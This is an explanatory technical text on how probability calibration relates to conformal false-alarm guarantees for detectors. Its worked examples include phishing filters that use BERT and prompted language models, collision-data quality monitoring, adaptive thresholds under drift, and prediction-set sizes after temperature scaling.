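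Experiments with conformal guarantees on other kinds of error gave similar results. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studies a gate that uses a score to decide which inputs go to a simpler, interpretable model. Recalibrating the score reduced its ECE from 0.18 to 0.06. The error guarantee held throughout, and the share of inputs sent to the simpler model changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. The paper also claims that better calibration makes the threshold more stable. A strictly increasing correction can't do that if the threshold depends only on the scores' ranks, so the small changes probably came from isotonic regression, one of the three corrections tested, or from how the experiment searched for thresholds.

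### When a correction does change the alarms

The most avoidable exception occurs when a team corrects the scores but keeps the old threshold. With T = 3.3 and the threshold still at 0.96, only emails with a raw score above 0.99997 would raise an alarm. Almost all false alarms would disappear, along with almost all detections. If the filter had instead been underconfident and the team had used T = 0.5, keeping a threshold of 0.9 would flag every email with a raw score above 0.75, and the false-alarm rate could be far above its target.

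Isotonic regression is another exception because it creates ties, which can change ranking measures such as the AUC, according to scikit-learn's documentation page *Probability calibration*. With a conformal alarm, any calibration email that scored at least as high as the new email before the correction still does afterwards, and some that scored lower may now tie with it. The new email's p-value can therefore only rise, so isotonic regression can remove alarms but not add any.

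Suppose it gives the same probability to all emails with raw scores from 0.93 to 0.98. Seven of the 999 calibration emails score above this range and 12 fall within it. The email with a raw score of 0.97 now has a p-value of 20/1,000, or 0.020, and no longer raises an alarm. The filter can flag about 0.7% or about 1.9% of legitimate emails, but no rate in between, so the operator with a 1% target has to accept 0.7% and misses any harmful emails in the merged range.

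*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) describes the same effect geometrically. Isotonic regression replaces the original ROC curve with its convex hull, which bridges the curve's dips with straight lines. An operator can set thresholds only at the corners of the hull.

Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps emails in the same order. But scikit-learn's standard calibration class, by default, trains several copies of the classifier on different parts of the data, corrects each copy's scores and averages the resulting probabilities. These averages can rank emails differently than the original classifier does, even though each correction is strictly increasing.

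With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can change the order of inputs for a monitor that flags those whose highest class probability is low. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, which have these class probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest:

| | T = 1 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.411, 0.294, 0.294 |
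| Second input | 0.512, 0.463, 0.025 | 0.428, 0.414, 0.158 |

The second input has the lower top probability at T = 1, so it is more suspicious, but at T = 3 the first input is. Raising the temperature raises the probabilities of unlikely classes most. The first input has two classes that gain substantially, while the second has only one because its runner-up was already close to the top class. With two classes, the top class has only one competitor, so the order of the inputs can't change.

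The paper argues that such swaps are rare because two inputs' top probabilities are equal only at isolated temperatures. This may understate the problem, since the inputs change order whenever such a temperature lies between 1 and the fitted temperature, and that range can be wide. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which the order of three images is different at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

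Ties and reordering change which inputs raise an alarm, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds if the team uses fresh normal cases to set a new threshold for the corrected scores.

### Why a p-value of 0.01 is not a 1% chance

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations of statistical results. The first is that a p-value of 0.01 means the tested hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. For an alarm, the tested hypothesis is that the case is normal. A p-value can't give the probability of this hypothesis, because its calculation assumes that the hypothesis is true. Even people with statistical training still make this mistake, and *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* counts it among the severe and widespread ones.

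To find the probability that an email with a p-value of 0.010 is legitimate, the operator needs to know how many emails of each kind get that value. With 999 calibration emails and no ties, there are 1,000 possible p-values, all equally likely for a legitimate email, so 0.1% of legitimate emails get exactly 0.010. Suppose that 1% of harmful emails do. The probability that the email is legitimate then depends on the base rate of harmful emails.

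| Base rate | Legitimate, p = 0.010 | Harmful, p = 0.010 | Chance that such an email is legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 99% |

The same p-value can therefore mean that an email is probably harmful on one server and almost certainly legitimate on another. At a 1% base rate, the 91% is also well above the 55% of all alarms that were false in the running example. The 55% is lower because it covers every p-value up to 0.01, and a useful filter gives most harmful emails p-values much smaller than 0.01.

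A high p-value doesn't show that an email is safe. A phishing email that closely imitates an ordinary invoice may get a p-value of 0.70. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value doesn't identify which assumption failed. An email with a small p-value may be harmful, it may be an odd but harmless newsletter, or the calibration emails may not represent current legitimate mail.

### Precision depends on the base rate

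The share of alarms that are correct follows from the base rate π, the detection rate (TPR) and the false-alarm rate (FPR). Of all emails, a share πTPR are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)FPR are legitimate and flagged. Therefore

precision = πTPR / (πTPR + (1 − π)FPR).

This is the identity that Chouldechova used, solved for precision. For a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, it gives the following values.

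| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

Every row uses the same monitor with the same false-alarm guarantee. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 0.1% without losing detections, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. Calibrating it to that rate takes roughly 10,000 legitimate emails.

Precision measured in one setting can therefore be badly wrong in another. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this with a detector that reports an economic announcement whenever the price of a US stock-index future moves sharply within two minutes. They ran the detector on three lists of candidate dates and could check each report against the official release dates.

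| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 140 Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 0% |
| 200 first Fridays of the month | 82% | 9.0% |
| 1,569 dates from the 6th to 16th business day of the month | 10.5% | 81.7% |

Precision on the third list was 18.3%. The formula gives 17.7%, whereas averaging the precision on the first two lists gives an estimate of 95.5%. The detector's false-alarm rate was about 36%, which cannot be estimated from the Federal Reserve meetings because every date on that list has an announcement.

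Low base rates can also reverse the ranking of two monitors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector, AIDE-ProGAN. If 1% of images are synthetic, the single detector has a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate is 9.4 times as high. Yet the ensemble had the better ECE, about 0.04 against 0.13. The paper acknowledges, however, that AIDE-ProGAN was the wrong baseline for comparing calibration.

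When two monitors face the same mix of cases, the one with the higher ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate has the higher precision. *HALLMARK* (2026) applies this to language models that check whether citations are real. When 2% of citations are fabricated, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags are genuine. This means it is only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated citation as a genuine one.

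### Random scores meet the target too

A monitor that scores emails at random still meets its false-alarm target. With 999 calibration emails and a 1% target, its false-alarm and detection rates both average exactly 1%. A monitor that reliably scores harmful emails below legitimate ones meets the same target and catches nothing. The expected results on the 10,000 emails from the running example are as follows.

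| Scorer | Legitimate emails flagged | Harmful emails caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 99 | 80 | 45% |
| Random | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Reversed | 99 | 0 | 0% |

The random monitor's detection and false-alarm rates are the same, so by the formula its precision equals the base rate. An operator would learn as much by picking 100 emails at random.

Tests on normal cases alone can't reveal the problem. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) proves that if the normal cases are exchangeable and their scores have no ties, the p-values of a batch of new normal cases have the same joint distribution whichever scorer is used. A histogram of p-values from fresh legitimate emails should therefore be about equally flat for the useful, random and reversed scorers.

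In the comparison by Luo, Yang and colleagues, detection varied widely among 37 models held to the same 5% false-alarm limit on background images. The best model recognized 79.8% of the 30,752 test images and the worst recognized 1.3%.

Since recalibration can't rescue a weak scorer, *proxymate* (2026) recommends replacing it, for example by retraining the model or giving it new features.

### ConformalGuard's email experiment

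*ConformalGuard*, the October 2026 study discussed in the previous section, compares conformal thresholds with three alternatives. Bista and colleagues assembled 39,935 emails from the public Nazario, Phishing Pot, SpamAssassin and Enron-Spam collections. About 29% of the harmful emails are phishing, and the rest are spam.

| Split | Legitimate | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 11,937 | 14,265 |
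| Validation | 1,705 | 2,037 |
| Conformal calibration | 2,000 | 0 |
| Test | 3,911 | 4,080 |

Three models scored the emails. BERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the training emails, produced 1,176 distinct scores. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were only prompted for a phishing probability, produced 11 and 10 distinct scores.

For each model, the researchers set a threshold in four ways. They used the validation set to choose one for the raw scores, one after temperature scaling and one after isotonic regression. They used the separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails to choose the conformal threshold. These are the false-alarm and detection rates at a 1% false-alarm target.

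| Threshold method | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.8%, 99.6% | 4.0%, 93.8% | 1.5%, 88.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.8%, 99.6% | 4.0%, 93.8% | 1.5%, 88.7% |
| Isotonic regression | 1.3%, 99.7% | 4.0%, 93.8% | 1.5%, 88.7% |
| Conformal | 0.6%, 99.5% | 0.8%, 87.5% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

Only the conformal threshold met the target for all three models. Temperature scaling gave the same results as the raw scores in every column, as expected, because the scaling is strictly increasing and the threshold was recomputed afterward.

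Meeting the target reduced GPT-4o's detections by more than a third. The model gave few distinct scores, and apparently no threshold had a false-alarm rate between 0.1% and 1.5%, so the conformal method had to choose the threshold at 0.1%. The result was identical at every target tested from 0.1% to 1%. Bista and colleagues say they would reject this scorer for a 1% target.

They then tried to get finer scores from GPT-4o by sampling its answers at random instead of always taking the most likely one. A single sampled answer per email gave 33 distinct scores, but the conformal detection rate fell to 28.5%. Averaging three answers per email gave 105 distinct scores and a detection rate of 73.2%, but tripled the number of model calls. The false-alarm rate was about 0.5% in both cases.

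Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 80.0% with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, but 17.2% of the decisions depended on the random draw. The same email could raise an alarm on one run and pass on the next, which is hard to explain to an analyst or a customer.

About half of the test set is harmful, which makes precision look high, at 99.4% for BERT's conformal threshold. At a simulated base rate of 2%, its precision dropped to 77.6%, compared with 70.7% for the raw threshold. Per 10,000 emails, the conformal threshold produced 58 false alarms and the raw one 83. Both were within the 1% target, so the conformal threshold produced fewer false alarms because it was slightly stricter, not because of the guarantee.

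Bista and colleagues also calibrated on legitimate mail from one collection and tested on another. When calibrated on Enron mail, BERT flagged 2.1% of legitimate SpamAssassin emails, about twice the target. When calibrated on SpamAssassin mail, GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of legitimate Enron emails. The other three transfers they report had false-alarm rates of 0.8% or less. The guarantee does not cover such transfers, because the calibration and test emails are not exchangeable.

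The comparison between methods is not entirely fair, because the conformal method had 2,000 legitimate emails that the other three never used. The experiment therefore changed the data as well as the rule for setting the threshold. Claude's threshold probably fell on a score that more than one email shared, so requiring emails to score strictly above it would probably have prevented most of the excess false alarms without a conformal method. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary threshold could reproduce the conformal result exactly if someone chose it with the test labels. They argue that the conformal method has the advantage of finding a suitable threshold before those labels exist.

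The detection rates may not hold on a working mail server. A simple text classifier identified which collection an email came from with 97.7% accuracy, so the models may partly be detecting the collection instead of the threat. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026, and the study doesn't show whether newer ones give finer scores. Before choosing a target false-alarm rate, anyone using a prompted model as a scorer can check how fine its scores are by counting the distinct scores it gives to a few thousand legitimate emails, especially near the top of the range.

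## What each kind of calibration loses when the data change

Both kinds of calibration rely on held-out cases that resemble later cases. When the data change, a filter can lose one property and keep the other, depending on what changed. The table covers four changes, assuming that the operator does not adjust the scores or the threshold.

| What changes | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Class probabilities |
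|---|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | Stays the same | Stays the same | Wrong until corrected for the new base rate |
| The mix of inputs, but not the chance of harm for a given input | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Stay right if exact for every input, but can fail if right only on average |
| The scores of normal cases | Can rise or fall, by at most the total variation distance | Stays the same | Usually wrong |
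| A new kind of failure appears | Stays the same | Can fall | Can be wrong |

### Only the base rate changes

Suppose harmful mail rises from 1% to 5% of all mail, but harmful and legitimate emails each look the same as before. This is called *label shift* or *prior probability shift*. The false-alarm rate stays at 1% because it depends only on the scores of legitimate emails, and the detection rate stays at 80% because it depends only on the scores of harmful ones. The filter now flags 400 harmful and 95 legitimate emails out of 10,000.

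The probabilities are now wrong, but Bayes' rule gives a simple correction in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

If a filter is calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and legitimate emails, a score of 0.8 means the odds that an email is harmful are 4 to 1. On a server where 1% of mail is harmful, the odds become 4 to 99, or a probability of about 3.9%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same adjustment for medical predictions.

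According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), this shift arises most often when the training data contain too many examples of a rare class, as in studies that recruit patients and healthy people separately. The correction may matter little when the classes are well separated. For example, a score of 0.9999 at a 50% base rate only falls to 0.99 when corrected to a 1% base rate.

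The correction works only if the old probabilities were right. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. If only 60% of the emails scored 0.8 were harmful in the balanced data, an email with that score on the new server has a 1.5% chance of being harmful, not 3.9%.

The operator also needs the new base rate, but can estimate it without labels. The overall alarm rate is πTPR + (1 − π)FPR, so

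π = (overall alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With 495 alarms in 10,000 emails, this gives a base rate of (0.0495 − 0.01) / 0.79, or 5%. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) builds a recalibration method on a version of this estimate that uses average probabilities instead of alarm counts. When the base rate is low, small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate matter. If the true false-alarm rate is 1.5% and the operator assumes 1%, a base rate of 1% is estimated as 1.6%.

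A threshold set on a random sample of all mail lacks the same protection, as do ordinary prediction sets, whose coverage is averaged over classes. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated three classes whose shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Ordinary prediction sets missed their coverage target after the change. Calibrating each class separately avoids this problem, and an operator who calibrates an alarm on legitimate emails alone already does this for that class.

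### The mix of inputs changes

Suppose a company starts receiving many more invoices, but an email with any given content is as likely to be harmful as before. This is called *covariate shift*, where P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. If the filter gave every email its exact probability of harm, those probabilities would still be right.

Real filters are usually calibrated only on average, and *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that an imperfect classifier can do worse after such a shift. Suppose 1,000 emails score 0.2. Half are newsletters, of which 10% are harmful, and half are invoices, of which 30% are harmful. Overall, 20% are harmful, matching the score. If the mix later changes to 100 newsletters and 900 invoices, 28% of the emails scoring 0.2 are harmful.

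The false-alarm rate can change too. If invoices make up 5% of legitimate mail and the filter flags 10% of them, but only 0.5% of other legitimate mail, its false-alarm rate is just under 1%. When invoices reach 20% of legitimate mail, the rate rises to 2.4%.

### Normal cases score differently

Legitimate mail may also start to score higher because its content has changed, for example when a bank adopts a new email template. If 40 harmful and 10 legitimate emails used to score 0.8, and the number of legitimate ones doubles, the harmful share at that score falls from 80% to 67%. The detection rate stays the same because the harmful emails have not changed.

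The rise in false alarms has a limit. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "A normal case scores above the threshold" is one such event, so

new false-alarm rate ≤ old false-alarm rate + d_TV(old normal scores, new normal scores).

If the distance is 0.02, a 1% false-alarm rate can rise to at most 3%. It may not rise at all, because the change may affect only scores far below the threshold.

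Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound for prediction sets that allows every calibration case to come from a different distribution. The bound uses the distance between the distributions of the whole dataset before and after swapping the new case with each calibration case in turn. If the cases are independent, this distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases. Martinez Gil and colleagues restate the bound for false alarms. The bound also holds when the distances are measured on scores instead of raw inputs, so a change in features that the model ignores does not loosen it.

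These bounds show that a small shift does limited damage, but an operator can rarely use them to calculate how much. Estimating the distance between the old and new data takes fresh normal cases, and an operator who has those can measure the false-alarm rate directly. For example, BERT's false-alarm rate was measured at 2.1% after a move between mail collections. A robot monitor's false-alarm rate can also change when successful runs on unseen tasks score differently from those in the calibration set.

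### A test on collision data taken weeks apart

Wang (2026), in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, measured how the passage of time affects a conformal threshold on real data. ATLAS is a particle detector at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, and physicists must decide which stretches of its data are good enough to use. Wang built the test from public data on 39,828 of these stretches, called *luminosity blocks*, which typically last a minute and came from 217 runs in 2015 and 2016. The study is independent, and its results are not ATLAS results.

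The main detector looks for defects in histograms of the particles recorded in each block. For each of eight test periods, Wang used earlier runs to set the detector's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, then counted alarms on clean blocks from later runs of the same year.

| Clean test blocks | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| All eight periods together | 1.0% |
| Six of the periods | 0.1% to 0.7% |
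| Fourth block of runs in 2015 | 2.3% |
| Second block of runs in 2016 | 3.1% |
| Calibrated on 2015, tested on 2016 | 2.5% |

The overall false alarm rate was on its 1% target, but no single period's rate was close to it. In the worst period, one run produced most of the false alarms. In one trained version of the detector, 79 of that run's 140 clean blocks raised an alarm, compared with 26 blocks in the other 29 runs combined. Without that run, the period's rate would have been 0.7% instead of 2.6%. Wang suspects a change in the settings that decide which collisions to record, but this cannot be confirmed from the public data. Blocks from the same run resemble each other, so false alarms come in clusters, and thousands of blocks provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent cases.

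The choice of score affected the false-alarm rate more than the passage of time did. The main detector compares each block with the rest of its own run, where conditions are fairly stable. Three simpler detectors compared blocks with averages from other runs, and their false-alarm rates were 9.1%, 14.2% and 19.4% at the same 1% target. A team can therefore make exchangeability more plausible by removing known sources of variation before calculating the score.

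### A new kind of failure appears

When criminals invent a new kind of phishing, an email filter's threshold calibrated on legitimate emails keeps its false-alarm rate, because legitimate mail hasn't changed. But the filter may give the new emails low scores and miss them. Its probabilities can also become inaccurate. Suppose the filter gives 9,900 emails a probability of about 0.002 of being harmful, and 20 of them are harmful. If 100 new phishing emails get the same score, the share of harmful emails in the group rises from 0.2% to 1.2%.

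Wang tested this by adding eight types of artificial defect to the collision data and leaving one type at a time out of the training. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found 43% of defects when it had trained on every type, but only 18% when the type had been left out. A simpler scan that needs no examples of defects found 25%. Detection of the strongest version of one defect, a dead region in the instrument that measures particle energies, fell from 80% to 4%.

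The detector even rated some strong defects of an unfamiliar type as harmless. Wang suggests this happened because deviations this large had occurred in training only in blocks labelled as clean. Training on a wide range of generic synthetic faults raised detection of unfamiliar types to 34% but lowered detection of familiar ones by three percentage points. The generic faults share a broad mechanism with the test defects, so a truly new kind of failure could be harder to detect.

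### Thresholds that follow the stream

When scores drift, the operator can let the threshold q follow them by updating it after every case:

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(e(t) − α),

where e(t) is 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adaptation. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a case without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The threshold therefore settles where about one case in ten raises an alarm. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

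number of alarms − αT = (final threshold − initial threshold) / η.

If the threshold stays within a limited range, the alarm rate must approach α in the long run, however the scores behave.

The adaptive threshold controls the overall alarm rate, not the false-alarm rate among normal cases. With α at 1%, the mail filter raises about 100 alarms per 10,000 emails even if 500 of those emails are harmful, so it catches at most about 100 of the 500. The fixed threshold in the earlier example would catch 400. If harmful mail disappears, the adaptive threshold falls until the filter flags about 1% of legitimate mail. To control the false-alarm rate, the operator would have to update the threshold only on cases confirmed as normal, including ones that raised no alarm.

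The idea comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for prediction sets. Their method adjusts the target level instead of the threshold:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label. The method therefore needs the true label after each prediction, whereas an alarm is visible at once.

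The guarantee of adaptive conformal inference holds however the data change, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual conformal guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream. With a 1% target and the step size Gibbs and Candès used, γ = 0.005, the error rate over 10,000 cases is guaranteed to be within about two percentage points of the target. With a larger γ, the guarantee is tighter and the method adapts faster, but the prediction sets swing between too large and too small.

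Gibbs and Candès tried the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility with a 90% coverage target. Coverage stayed near the target for all 12 stocks they examined. A fixed level clearly failed to keep it there for at least four, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

### Slow faults

An adaptive threshold also adapts to faults. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) calculates how much warning an operator gets before the threshold adapts to a fault. It is a single-author preprint from August 2026, and all its experiments are simulations.

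Suppose a fault permanently raises every score by δ. The threshold eventually rises by δ too, and each extra alarm contributes η to that rise, so the fault causes about δ/η extra alarms in total. The alarm rate then returns to α even though the fault is still there. For δ = 1 and η = 0.05, this is 20 extra alarms, and all 50 simulated runs produced exactly that number.

A gradual fault is harder to notice than a sudden one. If scores rise by c per case, the alarm rate settles at α + c/η for as long as the rise continues. With a target of 10% and c = 0.0005, the alarm rate is only 11%, even though the scores rise by 8 standard deviations of the noise over 16,000 cases. In one simulation, the alarm rate, averaged over a moving window, never exceeded 14% with a slow fault of that size but reached 26% with a sudden fault half as large.

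No rule can fully solve this problem if the monitor has to accept some drift as normal. If it must accept drift of up to v per case in either direction, a fault that raises scores by 2v per case while normal drift lowers them by v produces the same data as a harmless rise of v per case. Any detector that flags the fault must therefore also flag the harmless rise.

The alarm rate can still reveal somewhat faster drifts. Because each alarm makes the next one less likely, the rate varies less than it would if alarms were independent. Over 800 cases, Atarmla's formula gives a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, while the usual binomial formula gives 1.06. In 40 simulated runs with a drift that added 1.6 points to the alarm rate, a detector set with the correct figure of 0.4 caught the drift every time, while one set with the binomial figure caught it in 12% of runs. Neither detector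 raised a false warning in the tests.

The exact results assume that faults and drift add to a single score, and that the remaining noise is independent from case to case with a fixed distribution. The formulas are only approximate for Gibbs and Candès's version, which adjusts the level. The impossibility argument covers the worst case, so an operator who knows which drifts are likely may do better. Readers can check the short proof of the δ/η result, but simulations cannot show how often real faults are slow enough to go undetected.

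### Weighting the calibration cases

Another remedy is to keep the calibration set but give its cases different weights. The p-value becomes

p(x) = (1 + total weight of calibration scores at least s(x)) / (1 + total weight of all calibration scores).

Barber and colleagues suggest giving older cases smaller weights, such as ρ for the newest case, ρ² for the one before it, and so on, with ρ below 1. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target over a long stretch, while the coverage of the weighted intervals stayed close to it. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that fixed weights preserve the guarantee if the data are exchangeable.

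Giving older emails less weight reduces the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.99, the total weight is always below 99, however many old emails the operator keeps. The smallest possible p-value is therefore just above 0.01, so a monitor with a 1% target can never raise an alarm. With ρ = 0.999, a 1% target is possible, but the weights of old emails decay ten times more slowly.

If the operator knows what has changed, the weights can correct for it directly. When invoices grow from 5% to 20% of legitimate mail, each invoice in the calibration set gets a weight of 4 and every other email gets a weight of 0.84. In general, a case's weight is the new frequency of its input (under covariate shift) or its class (under label shift) divided by the old frequency.

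These ratios usually have to be estimated. Podkopaev and Ramdas estimated class ratios from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. In their test on wine-quality ratings, coverage was slightly worse than with the true ratios but much better than without weights. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates by computing confidence intervals for the ratios.

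Ratios are harder to estimate for inputs than for a few classes. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried to estimate them from the internal representations of four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. For three of the four, the estimation model separated old from new prompts perfectly, so every old prompt got the minimum weight and the weights were uninformative. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma, but Leong measured this for only one of five types of shift.

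### Recalibrating on fresh labels

Fresh labels make it unnecessary to estimate ratios. Recent normal cases for setting a new alarm threshold are usually plentiful, but refitting the probabilities also requires harmful cases, and at a 1% base rate, a random sample of 2,000 emails contains only about 20.

When Wang trained and calibrated on only the most recent runs, four runs were enough to keep the false-alarm rate between 0.7% and 1.1%. The detection rate, however, rose from about 22% with four runs to 43% with all earlier runs of the year.

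The labels must also be representative. If analysts check only the emails the filter flagged, they never see a new kind of phishing that scores low. A random sample of unflagged mail can reveal it, but the sample may have to be large.

### Testing for change

Labels are expensive, so an operator may want a signal for when to collect them. Conformal test martingales provide one by betting that the p-values in a stream are not evenly spread. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* recommends them for checking whether the conditions that made a calibrated detector valid still hold.

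The bettor starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each case by a factor that averages 1 if p-values are uniform. One such factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. If the data are exchangeable, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. This guarantee requires ranking each case among all the cases before it, with ties broken at random, because p-values that share one fixed calibration set are not independent.

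Leong compared two tests for change on the scores of the four safety classifiers. One was a window test, which compared a sliding window of recent scores with a reference sample, and the other was a variant of a martingale test. On streams without any change, the window test raised false alarms in 2.0% to 9.5% of cases, depending on the classifier, and the martingale variant in 0.0% to 1.0%. Leong does not prove a guarantee for the martingale variant.

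The sliding-window test detected 86.8% of the artificial changes, with an average delay of about 40 prompts when the window held 100 scores. These changes were large because most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were benign. On more varied traffic, the test's false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated it on representative data.

A test for change does not identify what changed. If harmful mail rises from 1% to 5%, the mix of scores changes and the test may raise an alarm, even though the filter's false-alarm rate is still on target. A new kind of phishing that scores like ordinary mail may not affect the test.

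## Methods that connect probabilities and error-rate guarantees

A team may want both probabilities to show users and a guaranteed error rate. The obvious approach is to correct the probabilities, then apply a conformal method to the corrected values. A strictly increasing correction does not change any alarms when there are two classes, but it can nearly double the size of the prediction sets when there are many.

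### Building an adaptive prediction set

If a model's probabilities were exactly right, you could build a set with 90% coverage by adding classes, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reached 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses this idea to motivate *adaptive prediction sets* (APS), which replace the 90% with a threshold learned from data.

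1. For each calibration case, sort the class probabilities from highest to lowest and add them up until the true class is included. This total is the case's score.
2. Sort the n calibration scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom as the threshold q.
3. For a new case, add up the sorted probabilities in the same way and keep every class whose running total is at most q.

Suppose a mail filter gives an email 0.55 for legitimate, 0.30 for advertising, 0.10 for phishing and 0.05 for extortion. The running totals are 0.55, 0.85, 0.95 and 1. With q = 0.90, the set is {legitimate, advertising}. Many implementations count only a random fraction of the last class's probability in each total, which makes the coverage exact instead of slightly too high.

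RAPS and LAC serve as comparisons. RAPS adds a penalty to APS for low-ranked classes, which keeps sets smaller. LAC keeps every class whose own probability exceeds a threshold. It gives the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are correct, but its coverage varies more from class to class.

### Better probabilities, larger sets

In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) tested all three methods on image classifiers. They fitted the temperature on 10% of each validation set, set the conformal threshold on a separate 10%, and measured the results on the rest, over 100 random splits. The table gives the average number of classes per prediction set before and after temperature scaling, at a coverage target of 90%. The last column shows how unevenly APS covers the classes, measured as the average distance from 90% coverage, in percentage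 points, among the 5% of classes furthest from it.

| Dataset and network | Temperature | LAC | APS | RAPS | APS class gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
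| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 5.0 → 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 1.80 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 0.94 → 1.05 | 3.0 → 2.2 |

Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90% in every row, before and after. APS and RAPS sets grew each time, while LAC sets barely changed. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the images got larger sets, about half got sets of the same size, and a small minority got slightly smaller ones, so a few extreme images do not explain the growth.

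Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with six calibration methods in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* On CIFAR-100, all six lowered a ResNet50's ECE, from 8.79% to between 2.96% and 4.39%, but enlarged its APS sets, from 4.91 classes to between 6.69 and 12.5. The method with the lowest ECE, which trains the network on blends of images, produced the largest sets. Coverage was again 90% throughout.

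Temperature scaling preserves conformal coverage because the proof holds for any score, provided that the temperature is fitted on data separate from the conformal calibration set. The prediction sets still change because an APS score sums several probabilities, so a new temperature changes how the cases' scores rank.

A small example shows why the sets tend to grow. Suppose a difficult calibration image, with class probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, determines the threshold q. Its true class is the third, so q = 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.90. An easy new image has probabilities of 0.88, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02, and its set contains only the top class. A temperature of 2 lowers the difficult image's score, and therefore the threshold, from 0.90 to 0.84. But the easy image's first two running totals fall from 0.88 and 0.95 to 0.62 and 0.79, so its set now has two classes. Raising the temperature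 affects confident predictions more than less confident ones, which usually determine the threshold. Dabah and Tirer prove that the threshold must fall as the temperature rises. They explain less completely why typical sets grow, since they analyse only small changes around one difficult case.

Xi and colleagues consider the larger sets worse and recommend lower temperatures. With the VGG16 network on ImageNet, reducing the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 cut the average APS set from 20 classes to 5. At temperatures between 0.12 and 0.2, sets from another network grew again because the computer rounded small probabilities to zero. Their method, ConfTS, chooses the temperature that brings the scores of true classes closest to the threshold.

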